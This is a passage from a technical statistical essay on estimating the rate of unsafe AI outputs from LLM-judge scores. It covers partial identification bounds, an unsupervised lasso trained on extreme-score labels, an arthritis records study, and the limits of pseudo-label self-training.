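They also show how much can go wrong when an analyst assumes purity. Their data include 1,000 responses with expert labels, 65% of them toxic, and one vote on each from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2. Suppose an analyst treats a response as certainly toxic when all three models flag it and certainly non-toxic when none does. All three flagged 4.3% of the non-toxic responses, and none flagged 14.2% of the toxic ones. That makes about 8% of the unanimous "toxic" verdicts wrong, and about 27% of the unanimous "non-toxic" ones. Assuming perfect purity gives bounds of 18.5% and 65.2%, so the true rate of 65.0% only just fits, and the upper bound would have failed if all three models had missed a few more toxic responses.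 These models are from 2023, and a current judge should make fewer such mistakes, but agreement among several models clearly doesn't guarantee purity.

### Bounding the labelling errors instead

Another approach is to label every output, including those with middle scores, and assume an upper limit on the share of labels that are wrong. Horowitz and Manski (1992) show in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* that if a share $Q$ of the labels are positive and at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all labels are wrong, the true rate lies between $Q - \varepsilon$ and $Q + \varepsilon$, cut off at 0 and 1.

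If we label the top band of the example log unsafe and everything else safe, 5,200 labels are wrong, or 0.52%. An analyst who knew this figure could conclude that the rate is between 0 and 1.02%. The upper bound is much better than 10%, but the lower bound is zero even though 99.48% of the labels are correct. Horowitz and Manski call the error share at which a bound stops being informative its *identification breakdown point*. For a rate, it is the smaller of $Q$ and $1 - Q$, which here is 0.5%. The rarer the flagged behaviour, the fewer labelling errors the analyst can tolerate before the data are consistent with no unsafe outputs.

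Knowing the 0.52% ceiling also requires knowing a good deal about the middle band, since 4,200 of the 5,200 errors are unsafe outputs there. The argument therefore still depends on the missing premise, which is now part of the assumption about $\varepsilon$.

Horowitz and Manski also give narrower bounds for *contaminated* data, where errors occur independently of the truth. In the example log, these would put the rate between 0 and $Q/(1 - \varepsilon)$, or 0.503%, which excludes the true 1%. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, uses earlier work by Molinari to translate the independence assumption into a minimum accuracy among positives and negatives alike. For this log, the labels would have to be right for at least 99.48% of the unsafe outputs, but they are right for only 49%. A judge's errors depend heavily on whether an output is unsafe, so only Horowitz and Manski's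 wider bounds, for *corrupted* data, are safe to use.

Molinari's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions with Misclassified Data* (2008) works with the misclassification probabilities directly. For a judge with two possible verdicts, these are the sensitivity and the false-positive rate from the flagged-share formula, and limits on them turn into limits on the rate. If tail sensitivity is at least $s$ and the tail false-positive rate is at most $f$, then

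$$\frac{t - f}{1 - f} \;\le\; \pi \;\le\; \frac{t}{s}.$$

With $s$ = 40% and $f$ = 0.02%, the example log's rate is between 0.48% and 1.25%. This is by far the most useful range so far, mostly because of $s$. But tail sensitivity depends on how many unsafe outputs receive middle scores, so the extreme scores can't provide a minimum for it, though a collection of known unsafe examples might.

Chen and colleagues applied bounds of this kind to their toxicity data. They used the expert labels to set lower limits on GPT-4's accuracy, 75.5% for toxic responses and 82.3% for non-toxic ones, and found a toxicity rate between 46.8% and 74.4%. This range is wide but informative when the true rate is 65%. If only 1% of the responses had been toxic and GPT-4 had made errors at the same rates, it would have flagged about 13.6% of all responses, and the same limits would have given a range from 0 to 18%.

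### Assuming that higher scores mean more unsafe outputs

It is natural to assume that the unsafe share never falls as the score rises, since a judge would be quite odd if its middle band had a higher unsafe share than its top band. The middle band's unsafe share then lies between 0.1% and 98%, the shares in the bottom and top bands. That adds between 95 and 93,100 unsafe outputs to the 5,800 at the extremes. The overall unsafe rate is therefore between about 0.59% and 9.89%, compared with 0.58% to 10.08% without the assumption.

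A similar assumption was much more useful in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020). Positive tests were almost always right, but Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its people by 6 April 2020. With nothing known about the untested, the bounds on the state's infection rate were more than 99 percentage points apart. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested people, who mostly had symptoms or had been in contact with a case. This narrowed the bounds to 0.1% and 51.7%.

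The assumption worked there because many of the people tested were negative. Even allowing for false negatives, only about half of the tested group could have been infected, so the assumption limited the rate among everyone else to about half as well. In the example log, the top band is 98% unsafe, so the assumption limits the middle band only to 98%, which rules out almost nothing.

Requiring the unsafe share to keep rising within the middle band doesn't help either, because the share could jump to nearly 98% just above the lower cutoff and stay there. Chen and colleagues conclude that if the analyst doesn't trust the extreme scores, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, even under several standard versions of the assumption that unsafe items tend to score higher. All of these versions allow for a judge whose scores are unrelated to the truth.

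A direct limit on the unsafe share of the middle band would lower the upper bound more. If the analyst could justify a limit of 10%, the upper bound would fall to 1.53%. The analyst can't justify that limit from scores alone, but could with human labels for a random sample of the middle band.

### When the bounds are narrow enough to use

The lower bound is often useful by itself. If the top band makes up 0.5% of the log and at least 98% of it is unsafe, then at least 0.49% of all outputs are unsafe, whatever the middle scores contain. That is enough to disprove a developer's claim that fewer than one output in 1,000 is unsafe. The upper bound of about 10% is much less useful, though it would rule out a claim that 15% of outputs are unsafe.

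An analyst can estimate the rate itself from the extreme scores only if the middle band's share of outputs is small compared with the rate. In the example log, that share is 9.5 times the rate. If the middle band held 1,000 outputs instead of 95,000, and the analyst knew the purities of the other two bands, the range of possible rates would be 0.1 percentage points wide and the estimate would be quite good.

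The reasoning guard model described earlier gave 99.8% of its outputs a score of zero or one, so its middle band would be at most 0.2% of a log. But if a judge gets a small middle band by giving hard cases extreme scores, it only moves its mistakes into the extreme bands, where they count as impurity. Moving the cutoffs inward has the same effect. Putting the whole middle of the example log into the bottom band eliminates the middle and lowers the bottom band's purity from 99.9% to about 99.5%. If this larger band were guaranteed to be at least 99% pure, the upper bound would be 1.5%. Checking that guarantee would again require labels from the old middle band.

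The requirements are hard to meet when the behaviour is very rare. OpenAI's grader flagged unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns. Even if the extreme bands were perfect, only about 26 of the 700,000 turns could fall in the middle if the range of possible rates were to be no wider than that. The share of unsafe turns in the bottom band would also have to be known to within a few turns per 100,000.

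Comparing two models is harder still because, as Manski shows, the width of the bound on a difference is the sum of the two widths. Suppose a new model's log has half the old top share, 0.25% instead of 0.5%, and the same 9.5% in the middle. With perfect purity, the new rate is between 0.25% and 9.75%, and the old one is between 0.5% and 10%. The rate could have fallen by as much as 9.75 percentage points or risen by as much as 9.25, so halving the top share doesn't establish that the new model is safer.

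## The sparse single-index method: learning from labels taken at the extremes

The bounds on the unsafe rate are wide because labels at the extremes give no information about the middle band. But the analyst has the text of every output in that band. If unsafe outputs have recognisable features, the analyst could train a model to recognise them using the top and bottom bands, then apply the model to the middle.

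Chakrabortty and colleagues developed a method that takes labels from the extreme scores and fits a *lasso* to them, a regression that sets many of its weights to exactly zero. They call the method the unsupervised lasso because it uses no true labels.

### Two weighted sums

Suppose that the analyst describes each output by $p$ numerical features, $X = (X_1, \dots, X_p)$. For a transcript, these might include its length, the number of tool calls, how often certain words appear, and whether it contains a refusal. Let $Y$ be the true label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and let $S$ be the judge score. The method assumes that

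$$Y = f(\beta^\top X,\ \varepsilon) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S = g(\alpha^\top X,\ \varepsilon^*).$$

Here $\beta^\top X$ is the weighted sum $\beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_p X_p$, and $\alpha^\top X$ is the same kind of sum with different weights. The terms $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon^*$ are random noise, independent of the features and of each other. Each equation is a *single-index model* because the features affect the outcome only through one weighted sum, called the index.

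The analyst wants to estimate $\beta$, the weights that describe what makes an output unsafe. The weights $\alpha$ describe what makes the judge give an output a high score. If medical vocabulary raises the judge's scores without making outputs less safe, it has a nonzero weight in $\alpha$ but zero weight in $\beta$.

The functions $f$ and $g$, called *link functions*, can be almost anything, and the analyst doesn't need to know them. Logistic regression and a hard threshold are both special cases. Because of this flexibility, the data identify only the direction of $\beta$, meaning the ratios between its weights, and not their size. Multiplying every weight by ten makes no difference if $f$ divides by ten first. The direction is enough to rank outputs by how likely they are to be unsafe, as long as the risk rises with the index.

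### Is the score redundant once the features are known?

The model also implies that $Y$ and $S$ are independent given $X$, so once the analyst knows an output's features, its score adds no information about whether the output is unsafe. Chakrabortty and colleagues need this assumption because they discard most of the data based on the score. Under it, the relation between features and label is the same in the outputs they keep as in those they discard. They find the assumption reasonable for medical records, where the features often cover most of what the file contains and a count of diagnostic codes adds little.

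The assumption that the score adds nothing beyond the features is harder to defend for a log of outputs. A judge reads the whole output, and the features only summarise it. Two outputs may have the same length, topic and number of tool calls, but only one of them contains working instructions for a weapon. A good judge will score that one higher, so the score carries information that the features lack. Richer features would help, but then a single weighted sum has to describe more of what makes text unsafe, and there are more weights to estimate.

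Extreme-tail surrogacy makes the assumption even more demanding. In the example log, 98% of the top band is unsafe. If the score adds nothing to the features, a perfect model given only the features would have to assign those 5,000 outputs an average unsafe probability of 98%. The features must therefore be about as informative as the judge on the outputs where the judge is most reliable. Length and topic are not nearly informative enough, though a detailed numerical representation of the text might be.

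Chen, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *The roles of pre- and post-outcome surrogates in semi-supervised linear regression*, give another reason for doubt. They separate surrogates that arise before the outcome, such as an early test result, from those that arise after it, such as a doctor's later notes. A judge score resembles the second kind, because the output already exists when the judge reads it. In their linear model, a surrogate of that kind depends on the features and also directly on the outcome, so it still carries information about the outcome once the features are known. They show that confusing the two kinds can bias estimates of the features' direct effects, but doesn't change their estimator of a model that predicts the outcome from the features alone. Their estimators use some true labels, so the second finding doesn't carry over to a method that has none.

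Many studies of noisy measurements instead assume that $S$ and $X$ are independent given $Y$. For a log, this would mean that among unsafe outputs, and among safe ones, the judge's errors are unrelated to the output's features. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would then be proportional, and the analyst could solve the problem simply by regressing the score on the features over the whole log. Chakrabortty and colleagues reject this assumption for medical records, because among patients who have a disease, those with more codes for it also tend to have more of the relevant medications. The assumption seems wrong for judges too, since a judge will probably score a long, graphic threat higher than a veiled one, even if both are unsafe.

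### The procedure

With a log of $N$ outputs, the analyst does the following:

1. Choose a small fraction $q$. Keep the outputs with the lowest $q/2$ and the highest $q/2$ of the scores, which leaves about $n = Nq$ outputs.
2. Label the high-scoring outputs 1 and the low-scoring outputs 0.
3. Subtract from each feature its average over the kept outputs, and do the same with the labels. Write $\tilde X_i$ and $\tilde Y_i$ for the results.
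4. Find the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde Y_i - w^\top \tilde X_i\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |w_j|.$$

5. Repeat step 4 for a range of penalties $\lambda$, and choose the one with the lowest value of

$$\text{BIC} = \text{average squared error} + \frac{\log n}{n} \times \text{number of nonzero weights}.$$

6. Rescale the chosen weights so that their squares add up to one, since only their direction means anything.

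The first term in step 4 is ordinary least squares. The second is the lasso penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and so pushes the weights of weak features to exactly zero. BIC, a version of the Bayesian information criterion, then adds a penalty for each feature that remains. With 10,000 kept outputs, this penalty is about 0.0009 per feature. Half the labels are 1, so their variance is 0.25, and a feature has to explain about 0.4% of that variance to be kept.

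BIC tends to keep fewer features than cross-validation, the more common way to choose a penalty. That suits this method, because some of the labels are wrong and the theory calls for a somewhat larger penalty than usual. Chakrabortty and colleagues chose BIC on that intuition and because it worked in their experiments, but they haven't proved that it picks a good penalty.

The method fits the weights by least squares, even though the labels are all 0 or 1. Logistic regression was considered, but among outputs with extreme scores its loss function can be nearly flat, so very different weights may fit almost equally well. Least squares has a unique solution as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of the others.

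### Why least squares works with an unknown link

Fitting a straight line to 0/1 labels uses the wrong link function, but it can still recover the direction of $\beta$. In *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989), Li and Duan proved that a regression with the wrong link can estimate $\beta$ up to a constant multiple.

Let $Z = \beta^\top X$ be the true index, and suppose that any other weighted sum of the features can be split into a multiple of $Z$, a constant, and a remainder that averages zero at every value of $Z$. The label depends on the features only through $Z$, so the remainder adds scatter without helping to predict the label, which raises the squared error. The best-fitting weighted sum is therefore a multiple of $Z$ plus a constant. Changing the link changes the multiple but not the direction. The same reasoning works for other convex loss functions, provided that the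 expected loss has a proper minimum.

Suppose that two features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and that an output is unsafe whenever $0.6X_1 + 0.8X_2$ exceeds 2. With plenty of true labels, least squares gives weights of about 0.032 and 0.043. If the threshold is 1 instead, the weights are about 0.145 and 0.194. Both pairs are in the correct ratio of 3 to 4.

The split into a multiple of $Z$ and a harmless remainder is an assumption about the features, called *design linearity*. It holds if the average of every weighted sum of the features, given $Z$, is a linear function of $Z$. Normally distributed features satisfy it, as do all elliptically symmetric ones, whose density has elliptical contours.

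It can easily fail otherwise. Let $X_1$ be an output's standardised length, again normally distributed, and let $X_2 = X_1^2 - 1$, which is high for both unusually short and unusually long outputs. Suppose an output is unsafe exactly when $X_1$ exceeds 1, so $X_2$ should get no weight. Least squares gives $X_1$ a weight of 0.242 and $X_2$ a weight of 0.121. More data wouldn't fix this, because including $X_2$ lets the linear fit approximate a curve in $X_1$. *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) shows that the bias in such cases is bounded but need not be zero.

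Transcript features are often counts or yes/no indicators, which are far from normal. With many features, design linearity still holds approximately for most directions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020) explain in *Prior Adaptive Semi-supervised Learning with Application to EHR Phenotyping* that two weighted sums with randomly drawn weights tend to be close to jointly normal, even when the individual features aren't. But this approximation seems least reliable for the sparse $\beta$ that the method is meant for, because a $\beta$ with most of its weights at zero is not a typical random direction. For example, if only three yes/no features have nonzero weights, the index can take at most eight values, however many other features there are.

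Even if the features are normal in the whole log, they aren't normal among the kept outputs, which come from both ends of the score range. Chakrabortty and colleagues therefore assume a form of design linearity that applies to the whole log and involves both $\alpha^\top X$ and $\beta^\top X$.

### What the tail labels teach a regression

Under these assumptions, they work out what least squares would find without a penalty and with unlimited data. They consider two regressions on the same extreme outputs, one with the labels taken from the score and one with the true labels. The best weights are

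$$w_{\text{tail labels}} = a^*\alpha \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_{\text{true labels}} = a\,\alpha + b\,\beta,$$

where $a^*$, $a$ and $b$ are numbers that depend on $q$.

An ordinary regression on tail labels recovers $\alpha$, the judge's weights, because the tail label only records which end of the scale the score was at, and the score depends on the features through $\alpha$. If medical vocabulary raises the judge's scores, the regression will link medical vocabulary to danger. Even with true labels, the regression would recover a mixture of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because selecting outputs by score distorts the distribution of features among them.

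The method needs something more to get from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, and Chakrabortty and colleagues use sparsity. They assume that at least one feature affects the judge's score but has no bearing on the true label, and that the lasso penalty is large enough to remove such a feature. Medical vocabulary can serve as the example. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Nearly all the tail labels are correct, so the two regressions have nearly the same best weights. The lasso estimate should be close to both.
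2. In the regression on true labels, medical vocabulary has weight $a$ times its weight in $\alpha$, since its weight in $\beta$ is zero.
3. If the lasso sets this weight to zero, then $a$ must be close to zero.
4. The number $a$ is the same for every feature. The best weights for the true labels are therefore close to $b\,\beta$, and so is the lasso estimate.

The argument is neat because removing one irrelevant feature gives information about all the other weights, but it depends heavily on the penalty being large enough. Formally, the lasso only has to remove such a feature in one possible sample, not necessarily the analyst's, and Chakrabortty and colleagues call this a very mild condition. In practice, the correction depends on the lasso removing the features that matter only to the judge in the sample the analyst has.

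Suppose that plain regression on the tail labels gives weights of 0.20 to explicit instructions, 0.10 to threats and 0.03 to medical vocabulary, and the true weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 0. If the features are standardised and uncorrelated, the lasso subtracts the same amount from each weight, stopping at zero. Subtracting 0.04 leaves 0.16, 0.06 and 0, which removes medical vocabulary but raises the ratio of the other two to 2.7 to 1. If medical vocabulary had a regression weight of 0.12 instead, any penalty large enough to remove it would also remove threats.

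The method works best when features irrelevant to safety affect the judge's score less than relevant ones do. It can do little to correct the weight of a feature that affects both the label and the score, but to different degrees, because the tail labels only show how the judge weighs it. If the judge ignores a feature that makes outputs unsafe, the tail labels give no reason to add it.

The two sets of weights have to be nearly parallel from the start. In the normal and logistic model discussed earlier, $1 - \rho^2$ must be no larger than about $1/\log N$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $\alpha^\top X$ and $\beta^\top X$. For a million outputs, this means a correlation of at least roughly 0.96, ignoring constants. The analyst could instead regress the score on the features over the whole log and use the resulting estimate of $\alpha$. With a million outputs, this would estimate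 the judge's weights very precisely, but however large the log, the estimate would never get closer to $\beta$ than $\alpha$ is.

### How much of the log to keep

A smaller $q$ gives cleaner labels but fewer of them. Apart from logarithmic factors, Chakrabortty and colleagues show that the error in the estimated weights is at most of order

$$e_q + \frac{1}{\sqrt{Nq}},$$

where $e_q$ is the share of tail labels that are wrong. The first term acts like a bias, and the second is ordinary sampling error.

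If $e_q$ shrinks like $q^\nu$, as extreme-tail surrogacy requires, the best choice makes the two terms about equal. Setting $q^\nu = (Nq)^{-1/2}$ and solving for $q$ gives

$$q \approx N^{-1/(2\nu+1)}, \qquad \text{error} \approx N^{-\nu/(2\nu+1)}.$$

For a million outputs and $\nu = 1$, the best $q$ is about 0.01, so the analyst keeps about 10,000 outputs. Ignoring constants, the alternatives look like this:

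| $q$ | Outputs kept | Mislabelling | Sampling error | Total |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.003 | 0.103 |

Keeping too much increases the error more than keeping too little. The best $q$ also depends heavily on $\nu$. With $\nu = 1/2$, the best $q$ is 0.001 and each term is about 0.03. With $\nu = 2$, the best $q$ is about 0.06 and each term is about 0.004. For comparison, the sampling error with true labels for the entire log would be about 0.001. An analyst without true labels can't measure $\nu$, so in practice $q$ is an informed guess.

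The guess can be badly wrong when unsafe outputs are rare, as in the example log. At $q = 0.01$, the top tail is exactly the top band, and the bottom tail is the 5,000 lowest-scoring outputs. About 2% of the labels in the top tail and 0.1% in the bottom tail are wrong, so $e_q$ is about 1%, as the calculation with $\nu = 1$ assumed. At $q = 0.02$, where the top tail was only 51% pure, $e_q$ rises to about 25%, whereas a power law with $\nu = 1$ would have predicted 2%.

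### Simulations

Chakrabortty and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew $\beta$. Each data set had 100,000 cases with 20 or 50 normally distributed features. With 20 features, four had a true weight of 1, four had a weight of 0.5, and the other twelve had a weight of 0. With 50 features, seven had a weight of 1, seven had a weight of 0.5, and the other 36 had a weight of 0. The score was a weighted sum of the features plus normal noise, and the label followed a logistic regression.

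To get the score's weights, they added a random amount to every true weight, including the zeros. The additions averaged about 0.26 in one set of simulations and 0.30 in the other. The score therefore depended a little on many irrelevant features, but more on every relevant one. They used $q = 0.02$ and $q = 0.04$, which kept 2,000 and 4,000 cases, and simulated 500 data sets for each setting.

The main comparison was with a logistic lasso that used 300 or 500 true labels and had the advantage of the correct link function. The unsupervised lasso still estimated the direction of $\beta$ more accurately in every setting. Its mean squared error was 2.5 to 11.6 times lower than the logistic lasso's with 300 labels, and 1.5 to 6.0 times lower than with 500. It was also 3.7 to 17 times lower than the error from using $\alpha$, so the extreme scores and the penalty improved on the score's own weights.

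The differences in ranking were much smaller:

| Weights used to rank new cases | AUC across settings |
| --- | ---: |
| Unsupervised lasso | 0.88–0.94 |
| Logistic lasso, 300 true labels | 0.86–0.91 |
| Logistic lasso, 500 true labels | 0.87–0.93 |
| Score's weights, $\alpha$ | 0.85–0.90 |
| True weights, $\beta$ | 0.88–0.94 |

The unsupervised lasso came within 0.01 of the true weights in every setting and found essentially all of the relevant features. On average, it wrongly kept at most 9% of the irrelevant ones, compared with 10 to 25% for the logistic lasso.

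The results are impressive for a method with no true labels, but the simulations suit it well. The features are normal, so design linearity holds exactly. By construction, the score adds no information beyond the features. When the features are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two weighted sums is roughly 0.90 to 0.95, so the score already ranks cases by nearly the right index, apart from its noise. The irrelevant features also have small weights in $\alpha$, so the lasso can remove them without losing the relevant ones.

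A less obvious advantage is that half of the simulated cases have a true label of 1, because the logistic regression has no intercept and the features average zero. The labels assigned to the top 1 or 2% of scores can then be almost entirely correct. With an unsafe rate of 1%, at least half of the top 2% would be safe, and even the top 1% would contain safe outputs unless the score ranked every unsafe output above every safe one. The simulations therefore don't test the method on rare outcomes, which is the case that matters for safety logs.

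### The arthritis study

The rheumatoid arthritis records are a harder test because they weren't designed to fit the model. Chakrabortty and colleagues had 37 features for each of the 44,014 patients, including mentions of arthritis and related diseases, laboratory results and medications. The score was the number of diagnostic codes for rheumatoid arthritis, counting only codes at least a week apart. They used the 500 expert chart reviews to train two supervised models and to test every model, but not to fit the unsupervised lasso.

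The method's weights changed little between $q = 0.02$ and $q = 0.05$, though it selected one or two more clinically relevant features at the larger $q$, including the drug methotrexate. Most differences from the supervised weights were small compared with the supervised weights' standard errors. The unsupervised and supervised models had nearly identical AUCs. A regression of the code count on the features, which estimates $\alpha$ from all 44,014 patients, did substantially worse.

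In this case, labels taken from the extremes were about as useful for ranking patients as 500 expert reviews. Chakrabortty and colleagues note that projects of this kind usually have at most about 500 reviews.

Ties at zero codes made both samples larger than intended. The samples contained 4,375 patients at $q = 0.02$ and 5,040 at $q = 0.05$. Subtracting the expected top tails of about 440 and 1,100 leaves about 3,940 both times, which suggests that around 9% of the cohort had no codes and entered the bottom tail. If so, only about 10% of the labels were positive in the first sample and 22% in the second, whereas the theory assumes half. Centring the labels allows for some imbalance, but the formulas for equal tails no longer describe the sample exactly.

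The upper cutoffs also look reversed, probably because of a misprint. The paper gives 45 codes for $q = 0.02$ and 70 for $q = 0.05$, but a smaller $q$ takes a smaller share from the top, so its cutoff can't be lower. The larger sample at $q = 0.05$ also fits a cutoff of 45 better than one of 70. This doesn't affect the main result.

More importantly, one of the 37 features was the total number of mentions of rheumatoid arthritis, counting both diagnostic codes and mentions in doctors' notes. This feature overlaps heavily with the score, which makes it much more plausible that the score adds nothing beyond the features, but also makes the test easier than it would be for most logs. The equivalent for a log would be to include something close to the judge's score among the transcript features. An analyst who used only length, topic and word counts shouldn't expect the same success.

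### Correcting the judge's weights with some true labels

Neykov and Cai, two members of the original team, later worked with Zhang and others on a method that depends less on the judge. They note that the unsupervised lasso relies on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ being similar. Their method adds a small sample with true labels and lets the label depend on the score as well as the features, which drops the doubtful assumption that the score is redundant.

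The first step is to regress the score on the features over the whole data set, which gives a precise estimate of the direction of $\alpha$. If $\beta$ were exactly proportional to $\alpha$, we would need the labelled sample to estimate only three numbers: an intercept, a weight for the score, and a multiplier for $\alpha$. A few hundred labels might be enough for that, even with hundreds of features.

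Since the two directions may differ, Zhang and colleagues let each weight depart from the multiple of $\alpha$ but penalize the departure. They apply a separate penalty to features that have no weight in $\alpha$. If the judge overweights medical vocabulary, and the labelled outputs show this clearly enough, the fit can reduce that weight and leave the others near the judge's. It can also give weight to a feature that has none in $\alpha$, which labels from the extremes can't do.

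When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly parallel, the theory gives errors comparable to those of a regression with only a few unknowns. If the judge responds to the right features in the wrong proportions, its weights still help identify which features to consider. If the judge's weights are useless, the method does about as well as an ordinary lasso on the labelled sample. The true labels also set the intercept and the scale of the weights, which a model needs to turn a ranking into probabilities.

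## Why a model trained on the extremes still does not give the rate

The single-index method produces a direction, which ranks the outputs. To get an unsafe rate from a ranking, an analyst has to turn each output's position into a probability and average the probabilities over the log. Write $z_i$ for the index of output $i$, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the log, and suppose that a logistic curve links the index to the label. Then

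$$\pi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + k z_i)}}.$$

The rate depends on the intercept $c$, which sets how risky an average output is, and the slope $k$, which sets how quickly the risk changes along the index. The direction gives every $z_i$ but not $c$ or $k$.

### One ranking, many rates

Suppose the index follows a standard normal distribution over a million outputs, and the judge's score ranks the outputs exactly by their index. The analyst keeps the outputs more than 2.33 standard deviations from the mean, which is about 1% of the log at each end. Here are four logs that differ only in $k$ and $c$:

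| Slope $k$ | Intercept $c$ | Unsafe rate | Purity of top tail | Purity of bottom tail |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | −5 | 17% | 99.95% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | −8 | 6.6% | 99.1% | over 99.99% |
| 10 | −5 | 31% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

All four judges are excellent at the extremes. With a slope of 5, any intercept between −8 and 8 keeps both tails over 99% pure, so the rate could be anywhere from 6.6% to 93.4%. (A rate of 1% isn't possible here, because a top tail holding 1% of the log would then contain too many safe outputs. Narrower tails would allow lower rates, but the ambiguity would remain.)

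The analyst has the same data for all four logs, including the tail labels, which come from the judge's scores and not from whether the outputs are actually unsafe. Any estimate is therefore wrong for at least three of the four logs.

Chakrabortty and colleagues treat the intercept as a nuisance parameter and remove it by centring the features and labels. If an analyst puts it back, the fitted line predicts the average label, one half, at the average features of the kept outputs. When the features are normally distributed, the kept outputs have the same average features as the whole log, so the average prediction over the log is 50%. This is right for the first row of the table and wrong for the others.

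The analyst can't infer the slope from the size of the fitted weight either. With unlimited data, least squares on the tail labels gives the index a weight of about 0.19 in every row. If the analyst keeps 5% of the log instead of 2%, the weight becomes 0.21. If the judge's score includes noise with the same variance as the index, the weight becomes 0.23. So the weight depends on how much of the log the analyst keeps and how noisy the judge is, but not on $k$.

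### A known link function does not restore the scale

Chakrabortty and colleagues argue that knowing the logistic curve is almost no help this far into the tails. If so, replacing least squares, which ignores the curve, with logistic regression would make little difference, even though logistic regression would normally estimate both an intercept and a slope.

In their model, an output is unsafe when the index plus random noise is greater than zero. The noise has the same spread everywhere, but the index gets larger in absolute value toward the extremes. Far enough out, the noise is almost never large enough to change the sign of the sum, so the label depends almost entirely on the sign of the index. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change that sign, so the labels carry almost no information about the overall size of the weights.

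The paper describes this argument as heuristic and specific to normal features with a logistic label. In its test, a sparse logistic regression with the correct curve, fitted to the tail labels, tended to recover the weights only up to a multiple.

Their model has no intercept, but an intercept would be hard to detect from the extremes in the same way. In the second row of the table, an output at the edge of the top tail has log-odds of 5 × 2.33 − 5 = 6.65, or a 99.87% chance of being unsafe. Without the intercept, the log-odds would be 11.65 and the chance 99.999%. The output would almost certainly be unsafe in either case.

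This problem is hard to avoid because the method works only under the condition that causes it. Tail labels can be nearly always right only if the true index is also far from its mean in those tails, so the method needs a strong index. But a stronger index makes the tail labels depend less on the noise, so they carry less information about the scale.

Human labels for the tails would help very little. If people read all 10,000 outputs in the top tail, they would find about five safe ones in the 17% log and almost certainly none in the 50% log. That difference is in principle enough to tell the two logs apart, but reviewers who made one mistake per thousand outputs would make ten mistakes. Labels for just ten outputs from the middle, where the index is near zero, would be far more useful. About five of those outputs would be unsafe in the 50% log, and most likely none in the 17% log.

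### A judge's score reflects more than the features

The worked example makes the method's task easier by giving the analyst the correct index. With a real judge, the index could also be wrong. One reason is that the judge's score probably contains information that the features lack. If so, the relation between features and labels at the extremes differs from the relation in the middle.

Suppose 32,000 outputs in the example log have identical features, perhaps the same length, topic and number of tool calls. Of these, 2,000 are in the top band, 20,000 in the middle and 10,000 in the bottom, and the unsafe share in each band is the same as in the log as a whole. The 12,000 outputs at the extremes then include 1,970 unsafe ones, or 16.4%. A model trained on the extremes, even with perfect human labels, would assign all 32,000 outputs a 16.4% chance of being unsafe. It would predict about 3,300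 unsafe outputs among the 20,000 in the middle band, which actually contains about 880.

The same model would instead underestimate the unsafe share of the remaining middle outputs, putting it at about 0.4% on average when the true figure is 4.4%. The two errors could partly cancel in the total, but only by chance.

The index will also be inaccurate if the text features violate design linearity, or if the judge's weights are too far from the true ones. For example, if the judge misses threats in a language it handles badly, a model trained on its scores would miss them too.

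### Pseudo-labels bring their own class balance

Machine-learning researchers often use a similar approach called *self-training*. They train a classifier on a small labelled set, use its predictions to label new data, and train again on these *pseudo-labels*. Many versions keep only the confident predictions, which amounts to keeping the two extremes.

Training on the extremes can produce a good classifier, but its probabilities reflect the mix of labels in its training data. For a logistic regression with an unpenalised intercept, the average prediction over the training data always equals the share of positive labels. That average is 50% if the analyst trains on equally sized tails. If the analyst uses the full extreme bands of the example log, it is 5,000 / 905,000, or 0.55%, the same figure as when the analyst discarded the middle. The average prediction over the whole log then depends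 on the fitted curve between the two bands, where there are no labels.

A classifier's estimates depend on the mix of safe and unsafe outputs in its training set. Suppose a phrase is ten times as common in unsafe outputs as in safe ones. In a training set with equal numbers of each, an output with this phrase has a 91% chance of being unsafe (odds of 10 to 1). In a log where 1% of outputs are unsafe, the chance is only 9% (odds of 10 to 99). An analyst could correct the classifier by multiplying its odds by 1/99, but would need to know the unsafe rate to choose that number.

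(Strictly, this correction works only if the training set is a random sample of the safe outputs and a random sample of the unsafe ones. Extreme scores tend to select the most obvious examples of each, so the weights could be off as well.)

Takahashi (2022) analyses many rounds of self-training in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*. The data form two normally distributed clusters, one for each class. The analysis uses the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers but lacks a rigorous proof. Simulations with 8,192 features agreed well with the analysis's predictions.

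When the two classes were the same size, self-training with enough rounds did almost as well as training on true labels for all the data. When one class was larger, it fell short, even after Takahashi chose the best penalty and confidence threshold. In theory, this happens because small updates should eventually make the direction of the weights optimal, but not necessarily the intercept. The penalty shrinks the weights a little in every round but does not shrink the intercept. With squared-error loss, the weights shrink toward zero while the intercept settles at a nonzero value. Eventually the intercept determines the prediction, and the classifier puts everything in the same class. In a log with few unsafe outputs, it would label every output safe.

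The direction also improves more slowly when one class is rare. At one of the paper's noise levels, Takahashi's formula for squared-error loss implies that alignment takes about ten times as long with a 1% minority as with equal classes. In the paper's imbalanced cases, the direction still wasn't optimal after hundreds of rounds.

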